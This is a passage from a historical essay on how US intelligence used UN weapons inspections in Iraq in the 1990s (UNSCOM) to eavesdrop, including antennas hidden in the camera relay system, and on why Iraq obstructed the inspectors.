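Even if the NSA had been completely honest, it would probably have held back useful material by mistake. The Iraqis used code words for people and equipment, and the inspectors who had spent years studying how Iraq hid things were most likely to recognise them. Similarly, Ritter had seen American analysts miss things in photographs that UNSCOM's specialists noticed. Butler, a diplomat with a large organisation to run, could hardly do the work of a team of analysts.

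Ritter said that by the time he resigned in August 1998, the United States had not once briefed UNSCOM on the new intercepts. Officials replied that they had cut off Ritter, not UNSCOM. Ritter may not have known what Butler and Duelfer were seeing. But he led the investigation into how Iraq hid its weapons, so intercepts that never reached him can't have helped the inspections much.

### Why they did it

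American officials gave two reasons for the takeover and the restrictions that came with it. The first was the danger to inspectors, which was real. In September 1997 an Iraqi officer pointed a pistol at Ritter's head near one of Saddam's palaces, even though no one had found a hidden recorder. The danger explains why UNSCOM needed automatic receivers, but not why the recordings had to go to only one country, since the satellite link could presumably have sent them to Britain and Israel as well.

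The second reason was Ritter. He had married a Russian, and the Justice Department was investigating whether he had improperly given classified information to Israel. Officials feared that Iraq would use the investigation as propaganda. That might justify excluding Ritter, but it would not justify excluding every other analyst at UNSCOM.

Ritter said that some American agencies attacked him because they saw UNSCOM as a competitor. In his account, UNSCOM had begun to do things that only national intelligence services normally do, and the Israeli link, which he ran, threatened the agencies' control. He complained that the FBI was investigating him for work that the US government had approved. He was defending his reputation, but the written American approvals would make his complaint fair.

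Ordinary secrecy may explain more than either side's account. The NSA had brought in some of its best equipment and did not want other countries to learn what that equipment could do. Gordon Oehler, a former head of the CIA's Nonproliferation Center, said that letting in the French, Chinese and Russians "would kill it" (Weiner 1999, *The Case of the Spies Without a Country*). The Americans could have acted for this reason without any plan to exploit UNSCOM, but they still ended up as the only people who knew everything the receivers had picked up.

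Ekéus has distinguished his own time at UNSCOM from what came later. Asked in 2000 whether UNSCOM had lost some of its independence, he answered "Later on, maybe," and declined to judge Butler. By 2023 he was much less worried about the Israeli connection becoming known, and he gave it a chapter of his memoir, titled "Working with Israel".

Ekéus's view of how much Iraq had left to hide matters more for judging the takeover. In his last report to the Security Council, in April 1997, he wrote that "not much is unknown" about the banned weapons capabilities Iraq had kept. Responsible Statecraft's *This diplomat tried to tell us Saddam didn’t have WMD* (2023) connects that report with the argument of his memoir. If he was right, the 1998 intercepts were less useful to the inspectors than those of 1996, but their information about Saddam's guards was as valuable to Washington as ever. Butler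 and Ritter both thought at the time that Iraq was still hiding a good deal, so they had more reason to want the interception to continue.

### The disclosures of January 1999

Journalists had known parts of the story for months. In the autumn of 1998, the Washington Post had agreed to leave out details of how the operation worked, after US officials said publishing them would damage national security. Kofi Annan, the UN Secretary-General, heard that reporters were asking questions and put the allegations to Butler, who categorically denied them.

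On 6 January 1999 the Boston Globe published Lynch's account of an eavesdropping operation that had begun in 1996 and was probably still going on. The same day, the Post reported that Annan had convincing evidence that UNSCOM had helped American intelligence.

Annan's spokesman replied the same day, in the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999). He said Annan had no evidence of any kind, "only rumours", and was not trying to make Butler resign. He also pointed out that the Security Council supervised UNSCOM and that Annan's office had no access to secret American intelligence. Annan was therefore badly placed to find any evidence, which made the denial less reassuring. The spokesman added that the charges, if true, would damage UN disarmament work in Iraq and elsewhere.

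Butler told reporters, "Have we facilitated spying? Are we spies? Absolutely not" (Lippman and Goshko 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). He told Lynch it was completely false that he had handed an intelligence function to the Americans.

The State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, was more careful. He said that, as he understood it, the United States had never worked with anyone at UNSCOM to collect information "for the purpose of undermining the Iraqi regime". This did not rule out that the Americans had collected information to find weapons and then used it for something else. Rubin also blamed the leaks on people on the 38th floor of the UN building, where Annan had his office. Other sources told the Post that Annan's advisers wanted to get rid of Butler, whom Russia and China disliked. Annan telephoned the US Secretary of State, Madeleine Albright, to say that he supported Butler.

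The leakers may well have had that motive, but much of their story was true. By 8 January US officials had confirmed that the United States had monitored Iraqi security forces on and off for nearly three years, with equipment that inspectors had installed or carried. They said the aim had always been to help UNSCOM and that anything else was a bonus. A senior intelligence official asked TIME whether the Americans were supposed to put their fingers in their ears when they heard something interesting. The officials admitted keeping material that might help to destabilise Saddam's government, though they said it had proved of little value.

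This confirmation is hard to reconcile with Butler's denials. He was one of the two people at UNSCOM who received the transcripts, so he must have known that the Americans were decoding the intercepts. He may have believed that he was getting everything relevant. In a later interview with Frontline, he said he had approved "gifts" of people and technology and could not know whether others had been "piggy-backing" on UNSCOM. He said it was wrong if they had.

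On 4 February Butler announced that he would not seek another term, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. In March the Post reported a separate operation that had used hidden antennas without UNSCOM's knowledge.

### Did the intercepts help to choose bombing targets?

The United States and Britain bombed Iraq for four nights in December 1998, just after the inspectors had left, in a campaign called Desert Fox. The defence analyst William Arkin studied the target list and communicated with almost a dozen officers and analysts who knew about the planning. In *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* (1999), he counted 100 targets. Forty-nine were part of the regime, such as palaces, secret police offices and guard barracks. Another 35 were air defences, and only 13 had to do with chemical or biological weapons or missiles.

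The list was precise enough to name the barracks of individual Special Republican Guard battalions and the office of Abed Hamid Mahmoud, who ran the effort to hide weapons. Installations connected with Saddam's protection made up a fifth of the 1998 list, whereas the coalition had hit only two in the 1991 war. Arkin wrote that UNSCOM's folders for inspecting particular buildings became the basis for the folders that pilots and missile crews used to attack them.

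This is good evidence that UNSCOM's work helped the bombers, but weaker evidence that the radio intercepts did. UNSCOM could plan an inspection from aerial photographs, defectors' reports and earlier visits, and Arkin didn't single out the recordings as a source.

The most direct evidence about the intercepts comes from American officials, who had good reason to play them down. They conceded to TIME that the NSA's devices had picked up information that could help to track Saddam's security team and provide details of possible targets. One said it had helped "only moderately", because the United States was already watching Iraq in many other ways. Butler told Frontline he doubted that the Pentagon would rely on any one source to choose targets, though he admitted he didn't know.

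Lynch noticed that the bombs had hit Mahmoud's home and several organisations that UNSCOM had been investigating. This suggests that the recordings helped the Americans choose targets, but Hussein Kamel had told the CIA about some of these organisations in 1995, before the interception began. The timing is stronger evidence, because American planning for the strikes started in October 1998, when the automatic receivers had been running for about six months. The American commander, General Anthony Zinni, would only accept targets that his staff had identified with a high degree of certainty, and intercepted calls could have helped confirm which unit was using which building. The recordings probably helped with some of the targets but are unlikely to have supplied most of them.

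Accounts also differ on whether the listening stopped when the inspectors left. TIME's sources said the UN had carried the devices out in its baggage. Lynch's sources said the Americans could still listen from a remote location, and Lippman and Gellman also found signs that the monitoring had continued. If it had, the system was running during the air strikes, when no inspectors were in Iraq for it to help.

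## Devices hidden in UNSCOM's cameras and intelligence officers on its teams

UNSCOM's chairmen had approved the radio interception that American officials confirmed in January 1999. On 2 March the Washington Post reported that American technicians had also hidden antennas in the system that carried pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to Baghdad, and had used them to listen to the Iraqi army. According to the Post's sources, UNSCOM knew nothing about this second operation.

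### How the cameras worked

Besides destroying Iraq's weapons, UNSCOM had to make sure that Iraq didn't build new ones. Many of the plants that could make weapons also had civilian uses, so UNSCOM monitored them instead of demolishing them. In the Arms Control Association's *Leaving Behind the UNSCOM Legacy in Iraq*, Ekéus wrote that UNSCOM drew up its monitoring plan in 1991, but Iraq resisted it and the system became fully operational only in late 1994. More than 100 people then worked from a monitoring centre in Baghdad. About 20 of them were scientists and other specialists who made surprise visits every day, with the help of some 150 cameras.

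UNSCOM's cameras and sensors monitored equipment that could help Iraq make banned weapons or missiles, according to the conference paper *Lessons from UNSCOM and IAEA regarding remote monitoring and air sampling*. Other devices took chemical samples from the air with nobody present. A plant that rearranged its equipment or began using it differently might be making chemical or biological agents.

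At first the cameras recorded on tape. Barton Gellman, who reported on the spying for the Post, told Frontline that someone from UNSCOM had to drive out regularly to change the cameras' batteries and collect the tapes. UNSCOM might therefore learn of something suspicious long after it had happened. It wanted live pictures, and the United States offered to build radio relay towers to send them to UNSCOM's Baghdad headquarters. An inspector who saw something odd on a screen could then send a team at once.

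Sources disagree about the size of the system. The CIA told Congress in August 2000 that the system had 30 cameras at seven suspected chemical and biological weapons plants, plus 23 air samplers at 15 chemical sites, according to Nextgov's *Iraq foils high-tech weapons inspections*. Ekéus's figure of 150 probably covers every camera in Iraq, including those at missile plants and those that still used tape. The Christian Science Monitor's *What Can a Defiant Nation Hide From World?* reported in July 1997 that UNSCOM was watching more than 300 sites with cameras and sensors, but that number presumably includes many sites with no camera.

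The sources also give different dates. The CIA report says the UN installed the remote system in 1995, while Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* dates the equipment for sending pictures to Baghdad to 1996. Both could be right if the work began in 1995 and the radio links followed a year later. The Post reported three years of spying, which roughly fits the period from 1996 until the inspectors left in December 1998.

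### What the Post reported

The Post based its story on American government employees and on documents describing the classified operation, according to its opening sentence, which the Institute for Public Accuracy reprinted. The technicians who installed and maintained the new system were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in it that could pick up microwave signals, which the Iraqi army used for calls between commanders and their infantry and armoured units. At least two other technicians, whom Washington had lent to UNSCOM to run the cameras, worked for the CIA, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*

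The towers were a good place to listen from. A former NSA employee told Vest and Madsen that the agency still needed equipment on the ground because a satellite picks up signals from such a large area that the right one is hard to find, and a weak signal may never reach it. An antenna on a relay tower could be much closer to the Iraqi transmitters, and it was unlikely to attract attention because people expected to see antennas there.

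Springer writes that the hidden antennas differed from the interception UNSCOM had approved because UNSCOM did not know about them and their purpose had nothing to do with finding banned weapons. When Ekéus agreed to let inspectors carry scanners, he could weigh the danger to them and the damage if Iraq found out. He could not do the same for the antennas, although his staff would have faced the consequences.

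American officials could defend listening to the bodyguards' radios as help for the inspectors, but they could hardly say that about calls between army units, because those calls had no connection with weapons. Gellman told Frontline that most of what the Americans learned from the antennas was unrelated to UNSCOM's work, and he called the equipment a Trojan horse.

The secrecy was deliberate, because American intelligence had found UNSCOM useful as a cover without trusting it as a partner. WSWS's *Spy revelations vindicate Iraqi charges* (1999), an article on a socialist website that fiercely opposed American policy, quotes an official who told the Post that Washington was worried about "protecting our independence of access" to Iraqi communications. The official did not want to rely on a multinational body that might change how it operated.

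Even Britain apparently didn't know about the operation. WSWS also relays the Post's account that an Iranian agent in Baghdad detected encrypted American transmissions and told Tehran the Americans might be using the UN headquarters to gather intelligence. Britain intercepted the message in May 1997 and asked the NSA to explain it, but the Americans still kept the operation secret. If this is accurate, Iran suspected the operation almost two years before the Post told UNSCOM about it.

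### What the White House, Annan, Butler and Ekéus said

A week before the Post's story appeared, a State Department spokesman had dismissed reports of American spies in UNSCOM as useful only to Saddam's propaganda. The Post noted that by 2 March, spokesmen for the White House, the CIA, the Pentagon and the State Department would no longer repeat their categorical denials. FAIR, a group that monitors the American press, later quoted that remark when it complained that newspapers had gone back to treating the spying as an Iraqi allegation.

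In the White House's *Press Briefing by Barry Toiv and David Leavy* (1999), reporters asked Leavy, a spokesman, whether Americans working under UNSCOM's auspices had sent Washington information that UNSCOM never received. He replied several times that the United States had "briefed the appropriate UNSCOM officials". He wouldn't say whether Butler was one of them, or whether the briefings covered what the Americans were doing or only what they had found. He said the Post's story contained "some inaccuracies" but did not identify any.

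An "appropriate" official could have been a single American. UNSCOM's deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, was one of the two people at UNSCOM whom Washington later allowed to see the NSA's transcripts. In Frontline's *What UNSCOM Achieved*, Ritter said he had once noticed suspicious activity in Iraq that looked like American intelligence collection, and did not believe that Ekéus had approved it. He took his concerns to Duelfer, who said he could not talk about it and warned Ritter that he would have trouble with the FBI if he kept pursuing the matter. Ritter gave Duelfer a page-and-a-half memorandum and took no further action. He admitted that perhaps he should have gone to Ekéus, but said he was "American, above all else".

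Ritter would not say whether this had anything to do with the antennas, and he acknowledged that he might have misunderstood Duelfer. But his story helps explain how Ekéus could have not known. By Ritter's account, an inspector who suspected that the Americans were misusing UNSCOM told another American and kept it from the chairman.

Leavy also told reporters that no intelligence gathered "to support UNSCOM" had been used in efforts to overthrow Saddam. This denial does not cover the antennas, because by the Post's account they were never meant to support UNSCOM.

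Ekéus, by then the Swedish ambassador in Washington, denied knowing about the operation. He told Frontline that whoever ordered it had shown "a fatal lack of judgment". His denial is easier to believe than Leavy's answers because it matches what the American official told the Post. Ekéus has also talked openly about approving the scanners, which were controversial too.

Butler refused to comment at first, and his spokesman denied that he had known. He later said in Frontline's *Richard Butler* that such an operation would have been wrong because UNSCOM had to be able to tell other countries that its business was disarmament. His denials in January had been misleading, so he is a less credible witness. But the antennas had been in place for about a year when he took over, and the Americans had no obvious reason to tell him about something they had kept from Ekéus.

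Annan said he had no direct knowledge of the spying and did not control UNSCOM's operations. In a United Nations statement to the press in January, his spokesman had said that Annan had heard only rumours. Annan now said he would have preferred everyone working under the UN's name to concentrate on disarmament, and he warned that the affair would make future disarmament and peacekeeping more difficult. Ekéus and Butler also worried about its effect on later arms control agreements.

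The Post's account is probably right. Its sources explained why they had deceived UNSCOM, and it would be odd for officials to invent that about their own government. The White House disputed only unspecified details. Leavy's refusal to answer proves little, because governments often refuse to discuss intelligence whether or not a story is true. The account is weaker because the public never saw the documents or the antennas. Iraq later dismantled the camera system, so its engineers had a chance to look for any antennas the Americans had left behind.

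### Nine CIA officers and a failed coup

Ritter also suspected the CIA of using an inspection to help overthrow Saddam. *CIA Was With UN in Iraq for Years* (Shenon, 1999) described this allegation from advance proofs of Ritter's book *Endgame*.

Ritter wrote that from the spring of 1992 he planned UNSCOM's largest inspections with a senior CIA officer, whom he called Moe Dobbs. Dobbs supplied men who could drive, organise supplies and run communications in a hostile country. They came from the CIA's covert action branch, whose specialists, Ritter told Frontline, also plotted coups. He said that Ekéus knew who employed Dobbs but the two of them never discussed it.

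In June 1996 nine of these officers joined the UNSCOM 150 inspection team, which tried to enter compounds of the Special Republican Guard. Iraq blocked the team for several days, and the UN condemned the obstruction. A CIA-backed coup attempt failed that month.

Other writers confirm the coup attempt. Hiro traces the idea to Muhammad Abdullah al-Shahwani, a retired Iraqi general in Amman who had three sons in the Republican Guard. In the autumn of 1994 he took it to Iyad Alawi, a leader of the Iraqi National Accord, an exile group, and the CIA coordinated the plan. Vest and Madsen, drawing on a book by Andrew and Patrick Cockburn, report that Iraqi counter-intelligence identified most of the plotters in advance. It had also captured a satellite communications device the CIA had given the plotters, and used it to tell the CIA's team in Amman that everyone was under arrest and the team might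 as well go home.

The CIA's presence on inspection teams is also fairly well established. American officials acknowledged that the agency had provided specialists, but Shenon doesn't report that they confirmed there were nine officers or that the officers had paramilitary backgrounds. The CIA and UNSCOM had no immediate comment on the book.

The connection between the inspection and the coup is much less certain. In 1999 Ritter said that he had no proof against Dobbs, only "a strong set of coincidences": the two events happened in the same month, and the plotters belonged to some of the units that UNSCOM wanted to inspect. He also recalled vehemently denying an Iraqi's claim that UNSCOM was helping a coup. The Iraqis had penetrated the plot and may have known something that he didn't, or they may have inferred a link from the same coincidences.

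By 2005 Ritter was describing a definite plan. In a passage that Loewenstein quotes, he wrote that the inspection was meant to provoke a crisis, which would give the United States a pretext to attack the Special Republican Guard and clear the way for the plotters. Musings on Iraq (2018), a blog about Iraqi history, repeats this account as fact.

In 1999, Ritter had said that the plotters came from the Special Republican Guard. In this later version, the Americans were going to bomb the Special Republican Guard so that the plotters could take over. This fits better with Hiro's account, which places the general's sons in the Republican Guard, a much larger force than the special units that protected Saddam. But it weakens one of the coincidences Ritter originally described, because the plotters and the inspectors' targets would then have belonged to different forces.

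UNSCOM also had an innocent reason to inspect those compounds. After Hussein Kamel defected, UNSCOM learned from him and others that the units guarding Saddam were also hiding Iraq's weapons, as Butler confirmed to Frontline. Anyone planning a coup had to deal with the same units, so UNSCOM and the plotters would probably have been interested in them at the same time even if neither had known about the other.

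The June date is harder to explain away. Ritter said the nine officers had helped to plan the inspection, so evidence that they had pressed for June would strengthen his case considerably. He worked closely with Dobbs and was well placed to notice such pressure, but the only evidence he offered in 1999 was the coincidence of timing. Pipes, who admired Ritter, called the claim "totally unproven" in *Endgame*, his review of Ritter's book, and Ritter's firmer account of 2005 does not prove it either.

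UNSCOM had a problem even if the CIA never used the inspection for the coup. Ritter acknowledged that Dobbs did not answer to Ekéus as Ritter did, and would carry out whatever tasks his government gave him. An officer could follow UNSCOM's orders during a week of arguing at the gates of a guards' compound, then describe the compound to colleagues who were planning a coup. David Kay, the former nuclear inspector, told Frontline that cooperation with the CIA had always been "a bargain with the devil", because spies would sooner or later use their access for their own missions.

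Ritter had more faith in the individual inspectors. In BuzzFlash's *Scott Ritter Tells the Complete Story Why We're in Iraq*, he said UNSCOM asked anyone it caught working outside the mandate to leave, and he blamed governments for how they used what the inspectors gathered. He had earlier insisted to Vest and Madsen that no American spy could have operated in Baghdad under UNSCOM cover without his knowledge, but veteran spies told them he probably wouldn't have known. The Post's story, published a few weeks later, suggests the veterans were right, since it described intelligence operatives who had been maintaining UNSCOM's equipment for years.

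### Did France and Russia do the same?

Vest and Madsen assert that France and Russia, which wanted to do business with Iraq, used inspectors as spies for their own ends. They give no name, date, operation or source for the claim. Both countries did have a motive, though that is not evidence that they spied. According to Frontline's programme, France was looking for reconstruction and oil deals, and Russia hoped to recover billions of dollars that Saddam owed it for weapons.

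Kay gives better evidence that their intelligence officers were on the teams. He told USA Today that he had personally taken the first British and French intelligence officers into Iraq, and one from the "GB", as WSWS prints it, presumably the Soviet KGB. He added that they all brought different skills, and he was not accusing them of anything.

These officers probably reported to their governments when they got home. UNSCOM made its experts sign an agreement not to give information to unauthorised people while they worked for it. But Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, told Frontline he took it for granted that a Russian, a Frenchman or an American would be debriefed afterwards. He was describing an assumption and did not mention a particular case.

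France and Russia probably learned a good deal from their inspectors, as Britain and the United States did through their office in Bahrain. There is no comparable evidence that France or Russia hid equipment in UNSCOM's systems or used an inspection as cover for a separate operation. They also had less opportunity, because the Americans had built the relay system and supplied the people who maintained it.

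### Why UNSCOM could not check the equipment

UNSCOM had little technology of its own, and American weapons laboratories did some of the design work on monitoring. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, produced *The development of a monitoring system for use in Iraq* (1996) for a workshop on arms control technology. The paper does not implicate the laboratory in the spying, but it shows how much UNSCOM relied on one member state for equipment as well as intelligence.

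The camera system included sensors to detect tampering, which made sense when the likely culprit was an Iraqi plant manager who wanted to block a camera. The sensors were no use against the technicians who had installed them along with the cameras. The secrecy agreements that UNSCOM's experts signed did not help either, because they only restricted what people might repeat and did not cover signals that a relay tower might pick up.

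The antennas would have been hard to find because an antenna that only receives gives off almost no signal. Someone would have had to open the equipment and recognise a part that didn't belong there. But the Americans also had to transmit the calls they intercepted, and the Iranian agent seems to have noticed those transmissions. A radio engineer working for UNSCOM might have noticed them too, but the people who knew the system best had hidden the antennas in it.

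UNSCOM could have asked engineers from another country to take a relay apart. The Americans might have refused to let, say, a Russian examine their equipment, but that would at least have been a warning. UNSCOM could also have bought ordinary commercial relays and trained its own staff to install them, or kept collecting tapes by car and gone without live pictures. All of these options would have taken time or money, and the American system was free. UNSCOM had no engineers of its own who could build the relays or take them apart, so it had to rely on what the Americans said was inside.

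## Did fear of spying cause Iraq's obstruction?

Iraq complained for years that UNSCOM's inspectors were spies, and some of them were. If fear of spying was why Iraq obstructed inspections, the spying also helped to bring about the American-led invasion of 2003, because Washington took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons. The evidence suggests that this fear explains only part of the obstruction. It largely explains which buildings Iraq kept inspectors out of after 1995, but not why Iraq lied to them in 1991, and it was only one of several reasons why Iraq stopped cooperating in 1998.

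Iraq had much less to hide than its behaviour suggested. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the 2003 invasion, found that in July 1991 Saddam had ordered Hussein Kamel to destroy large numbers of undeclared weapons in secret. Iraq failed to document the destruction, so it couldn't later prove that the weapons were gone. Amir al-Sa'adi, one of Saddam's advisers, thought this decision had done Iraq as much harm as invading Kuwait. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes too, though several senior officials believed that Saddam meant to revive them once sanctions ended.

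Historians know an unusual amount about what Saddam was thinking, because he recorded many of his meetings and the invading forces captured the recordings. American interrogators also questioned his officials, but their accounts are less reliable. *The Quartet*, an annex to the Survey Group's report, says that detainees often played down their own part and blamed people who had died or fled abroad. Charles Duelfer, who led the group when it reported in 2004, had been UNSCOM's deputy chairman, so he was judging events in which he had taken part.

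### Protecting Saddam's guards

Gregory Koblentz, a political scientist at George Mason University, argued in 2018 that Iraq obstructed UNSCOM in the late 1990s to shield the organisations that kept Saddam alive. Coe and Vaynman summarise his evidence in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) and use it to support a general theory. Inspectors couldn't investigate how the Special Security Organization hid weapons without also learning how it guarded Saddam. The United States was helping Saddam's opponents try to overthrow him, so anything inspectors learned about the security of his palaces could be useful to the next plotters.

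The captured recordings support this. In some, Saddam and his senior officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. One recording that Koblentz uses is probably from 13 June 1996. That month, UNSCOM tried to enter the guards' compounds and a CIA-backed coup failed. Koblentz also found that almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved palaces or Saddam's security organisations.

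That pattern is less conclusive than it looks, because UNSCOM went to those sites thinking the guards were hiding weapons, and Iraq would have blocked the same doors if UNSCOM had been right. The material Iraq removed from the buildings is better evidence. Two senior officers of the Special Security Organization told interrogators that Saddam's son Qusay had given orders to hide certain papers when inspectors came, including Saddam's own orders, war plans, staff lists, financial records and anything about Saddam's family. Officers took the papers home and brought them back after the inspectors left. The papers need not have had anything to do with banned weapons, but an inspector who saw an officer hurrying away with a box had no way of knowing that.

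Koblentz's explanation fits the early 1990s much less well, and he doesn't apply it to that period. In those years the Special Republican Guard was hiding missiles, uranium enrichment equipment and truckloads of technical documents. Iraq surrounded the inspectors in the Baghdad car park in 1991 because they had found plans for a nuclear weapon. UNSCOM didn't focus on the people closest to Saddam until after Kamel defected in August 1995, when it began to look for documents more than for weapons. The disputes over palaces and guards came after that.

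Even in the late 1990s Iraq had other things to hide. In July 1998 an inspector at air force headquarters found a paper listing the chemical munitions Iraq had used in its war with Iran in the 1980s. Iraqi officials grabbed it from the inspector. Husam Amin, who ran the Iraqi body that dealt with UNSCOM, later said Iraq feared Iran would use such papers to sue for compensation. The inspectors had waited at the gate for more than an hour, and a court jailed the brigadier who had failed to hide the paper in that time.

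### How Iraq spied on the inspectors

Iraq treated the inspections as a counter-intelligence problem from early on. The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) reported that by June 1992 inspectors were complaining they could not talk securely in their hotels or with New York because of Iraqi bugs. The American government wanted the UN to build offices with shielded rooms near an Iraqi airport.

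The Iraqi Intelligence Service did most of the eavesdropping. Its signals directorate, M17, bugged hotel rooms and intercepted telephone calls, and the officials who escorted UNSCOM's convoys carried interception equipment in their cars. Another section watched the UN's staff in Iraq. The service also ran more than 40 businesses, including hotels and restaurants, to gather information on foreigners.

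Saddam ordered the service to recruit inspectors, especially Americans, by promising them favourable business deals once they left the UN. The service assigned Tariq Aziz, the deputy prime minister, and an Iraqi-American to try to recruit one American inspector. A former security officer told the Survey Group that Iraq did recruit sources on the inspection teams, but the group's account of this doesn't name any.

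Iraq badly wanted to know where the inspectors would go next. In 1991 this was often easy, because UNSCOM gave 24 hours' notice of many visits. Iraq could then move material out and bring it back later. Finding out took more effort in later years. The Special Security Organization helped to plan UNSCOM's flights, which gave it early warning, and it attached an officer to inspection teams. When he learned which site a team was heading for, he warned the people there in code by walkie-talkie. An officer at the site could then use any means necessary to keep the inspectors out until his colleagues had removed whatever they wanted to hide.

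*Former U.N. Weapons Inspectors Describe Iraq's Concealment Tactics* (Silverman, 2002) reports Duelfer as saying that Iraq also compiled profiles of individual inspectors and followed their travel long before they reached Baghdad. An Iraqi official asked one inspector, who had moved from Salt Lake City to Minneapolis days before she flew to Iraq, how far apart the two cities were.

M17 had orders both to identify spies and to discover which sites the inspectors would visit, so its work is consistent with a government hiding weapons and with one afraid of a coup. But its work shows that Iraq could learn a good deal about UNSCOM's dealings with foreign intelligence services. According to Koblentz, Iraq listened to supposedly secure calls, obtained copies of the inspectors' faxes, and knew about UNSCOM's cooperation with Israel no later than early 1998.

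The antennas that American technicians hid in UNSCOM's relay system could have made Iraq less cooperative only if Iraq had found out about them or guessed. But Saddam had other grounds for suspicion, including a coup plot that his own agents had penetrated. His intelligence service believed that all foreigners wanted to learn about either his security arrangements or military secrets.

### A bluff aimed at Iran

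After the invasion, many people concluded that Saddam had let inspectors destroy his weapons but bluffed so that Iran, Israel and his enemies at home would think he might have kept some. This view is often called "deterrence by doubt".

Saddam certainly feared Iran. According to *The Quartet*, his closest advisers put security against Iran first and believed that chemical weapons and missiles had saved Iraq in the war of the 1980s. *Beware of Dog*, a student essay on the FBI's interrogation of Saddam, says a wish to deter Iran is a feasible explanation for his behaviour. But this is mostly evidence that he wanted such weapons and might have rebuilt them later, not that he obstructed inspectors to make Iran think he already had them.

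Koblentz found no evidence for the bluff in the captured records and a good deal against it. Pauly (2025) reviewed the records again in *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a chapter of *The art of coercion*, and found no new evidence for it. At a meeting in 1998, about a week before breaking with UNSCOM, Saddam worried that even his own colleagues might suspect him of keeping weapons, and told them, "We have nothing; not even one screw." Duelfer wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2010) that Saddam also assumed the Americans knew this.

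Iraq's public behaviour doesn't look much like a bluff either. It denied having banned weapons, and its minister for military industry threatened employees with death if they kept papers or equipment from the old programmes. A government that wanted to seem armed would also have had reason to be secretive about its chemical plants and missile factories, but Iraq resisted most fiercely at Saddam's palaces and security offices. Saddam may have welcomed some uncertainty in Tehran as a side effect, but there is little sign that he planned it.

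### Sanctions that would never end

Pauly thinks Saddam's main problem was that he saw no way to get the sanctions lifted. A threat works only if the target believes that giving in will stop the punishment. Pauly calls the difficulty of convincing the target of this the "assurance dilemma", and argues that it drove Iraq's behaviour throughout the 1990s.

Iraq's conduct in 1995 fits this well. Before Kamel defected, Saddam's advisers debated how much to admit about germ weapons. They wanted to reveal enough for France and Russia to defend Iraq in the Security Council, but nothing that would give the Americans a new reason to punish it. Once Kamel was in Jordan and talking, there was no point in hiding what he knew, so Iraq handed over boxes of documents. In response, UNSCOM became more suspicious and demanded access to more sensitive places. After the war, the CIA concluded that the Iraqis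 had genuinely tried to come clean, and had taken UNSCOM's new investigation as proof that the search for weapons was a pretext for removing Saddam.

American officials gave Iraq's leaders good reason to think that sanctions would continue even if they cooperated. In March 1997 Madeleine Albright, the Secretary of State, rejected the view that sanctions should end if Iraq met its obligations on weapons. In October 1998 Congress made it American policy to overthrow Saddam. Ekéus later said that UNSCOM's approach depended on a credible promise to lift sanctions, which would have been too politically damaging for American leaders to make. Saddam told his advisers more than once that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them.

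The timing of the final break also supports Pauly. In June 1998 news leaked that tests had found traces linked to VX, a nerve agent, on fragments of Iraqi missile warheads. The air force paper turned up in July. In early August Aziz demanded that Butler certify that Iraq had disarmed, and Butler refused. Iraq suspended cooperation on 5 August and stopped all of UNSCOM's work on 31 October. The Survey Group concluded that Saddam and his ministers had realised by August that they would never satisfy UNSCOM and the Security Council. It also listed Saddam's sensitivity about his palaces among the things that had soured relations.

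But Saddam was partly to blame for the lack of reward he complained about. In a recording from August 1991, he says that he has given the Americans "everything" and received nothing in return. He had probably destroyed most of the weapons by then, but he had done it secretly, and he was still concealing his germ-weapons programme and much of his nuclear programme. No one could have rewarded him for disarmament that he hid. Despair about sanctions also explains a complete break with the inspectors better than it explains why Iraq let them into hundreds of factories but fought over access to palaces.

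Saddam's own officials caused some of the obstruction. Braut-Hegghammer (2020), in *Cheater's Dilemma*, argues that Iraq's leaders could expect no relief whether they revealed more or kept denying, and that they struggled to make subordinates carry out their decisions. In Pauly's summary of this argument, officials were afraid to disclose things even when they had permission, in case Saddam turned on them. Some of what looked to inspectors like a policy of obstruction was probably officials protecting themselves.

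### Why inspections can make a deal harder

Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals rarely agree to limit their weapons. Two rivals that both spend heavily on arms may end up no better placed than before, so both should prefer a deal that saves the money. Fear of cheating is only part of the explanation, because a state could let its rival look everywhere. They explain the rest by a transparency-security trade-off, in which access wide enough to prove compliance may also reveal what an enemy needs for an attack.

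In their model, one state might arm and another watches it. If the watcher can see enough with its own satellites and spies, the two can make a deal without inspections. The would-be cheater must expect to lose at least as much as it gains:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here k is the cost of trying to build weapons in a given period and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds. If it fails, the watcher detects it with probability τ. S is the joint benefit of keeping the deal, which is the most the watcher can offer as a reward. G is what the cheater gains by becoming armed instead of being caught and punished, and δ, a little below 1, discounts the next period. The left side includes both successful and detected cheating because the model assumes that new weapons soon become known and end the deal.

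If λ is 0.1, S is 10, G is 60 and k is 1, and we ignore the discount, then to make cheating unattractive the watcher has to detect about 44 per cent of failed attempts. If its own spies catch only 20 per cent, it needs the other state to be more open.

Coe and Vaynman show that if inspectors learned only whether a state was arming, some level of access would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat. But inspectors also learn military details, such as where the guards sleep and which building holds the radios. This improves the monitoring state's prospects in a war, perhaps so much that it would do better to attack than to keep the deal. A deal can therefore work only if some level of access is enough to detect cheating without making an attack worthwhile.

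Coe and Vaynman argue that this happened in Iraq. Iraq had come close to a nuclear bomb before 1991 and had kept the scientists who could try again, so it was strongly tempted to cheat. American intelligence had missed much of the earlier programme and could not watch Iraq reliably from outside. Only very intrusive inspections would have been enough to detect cheating, and these would have exposed Saddam to the people trying to overthrow him.

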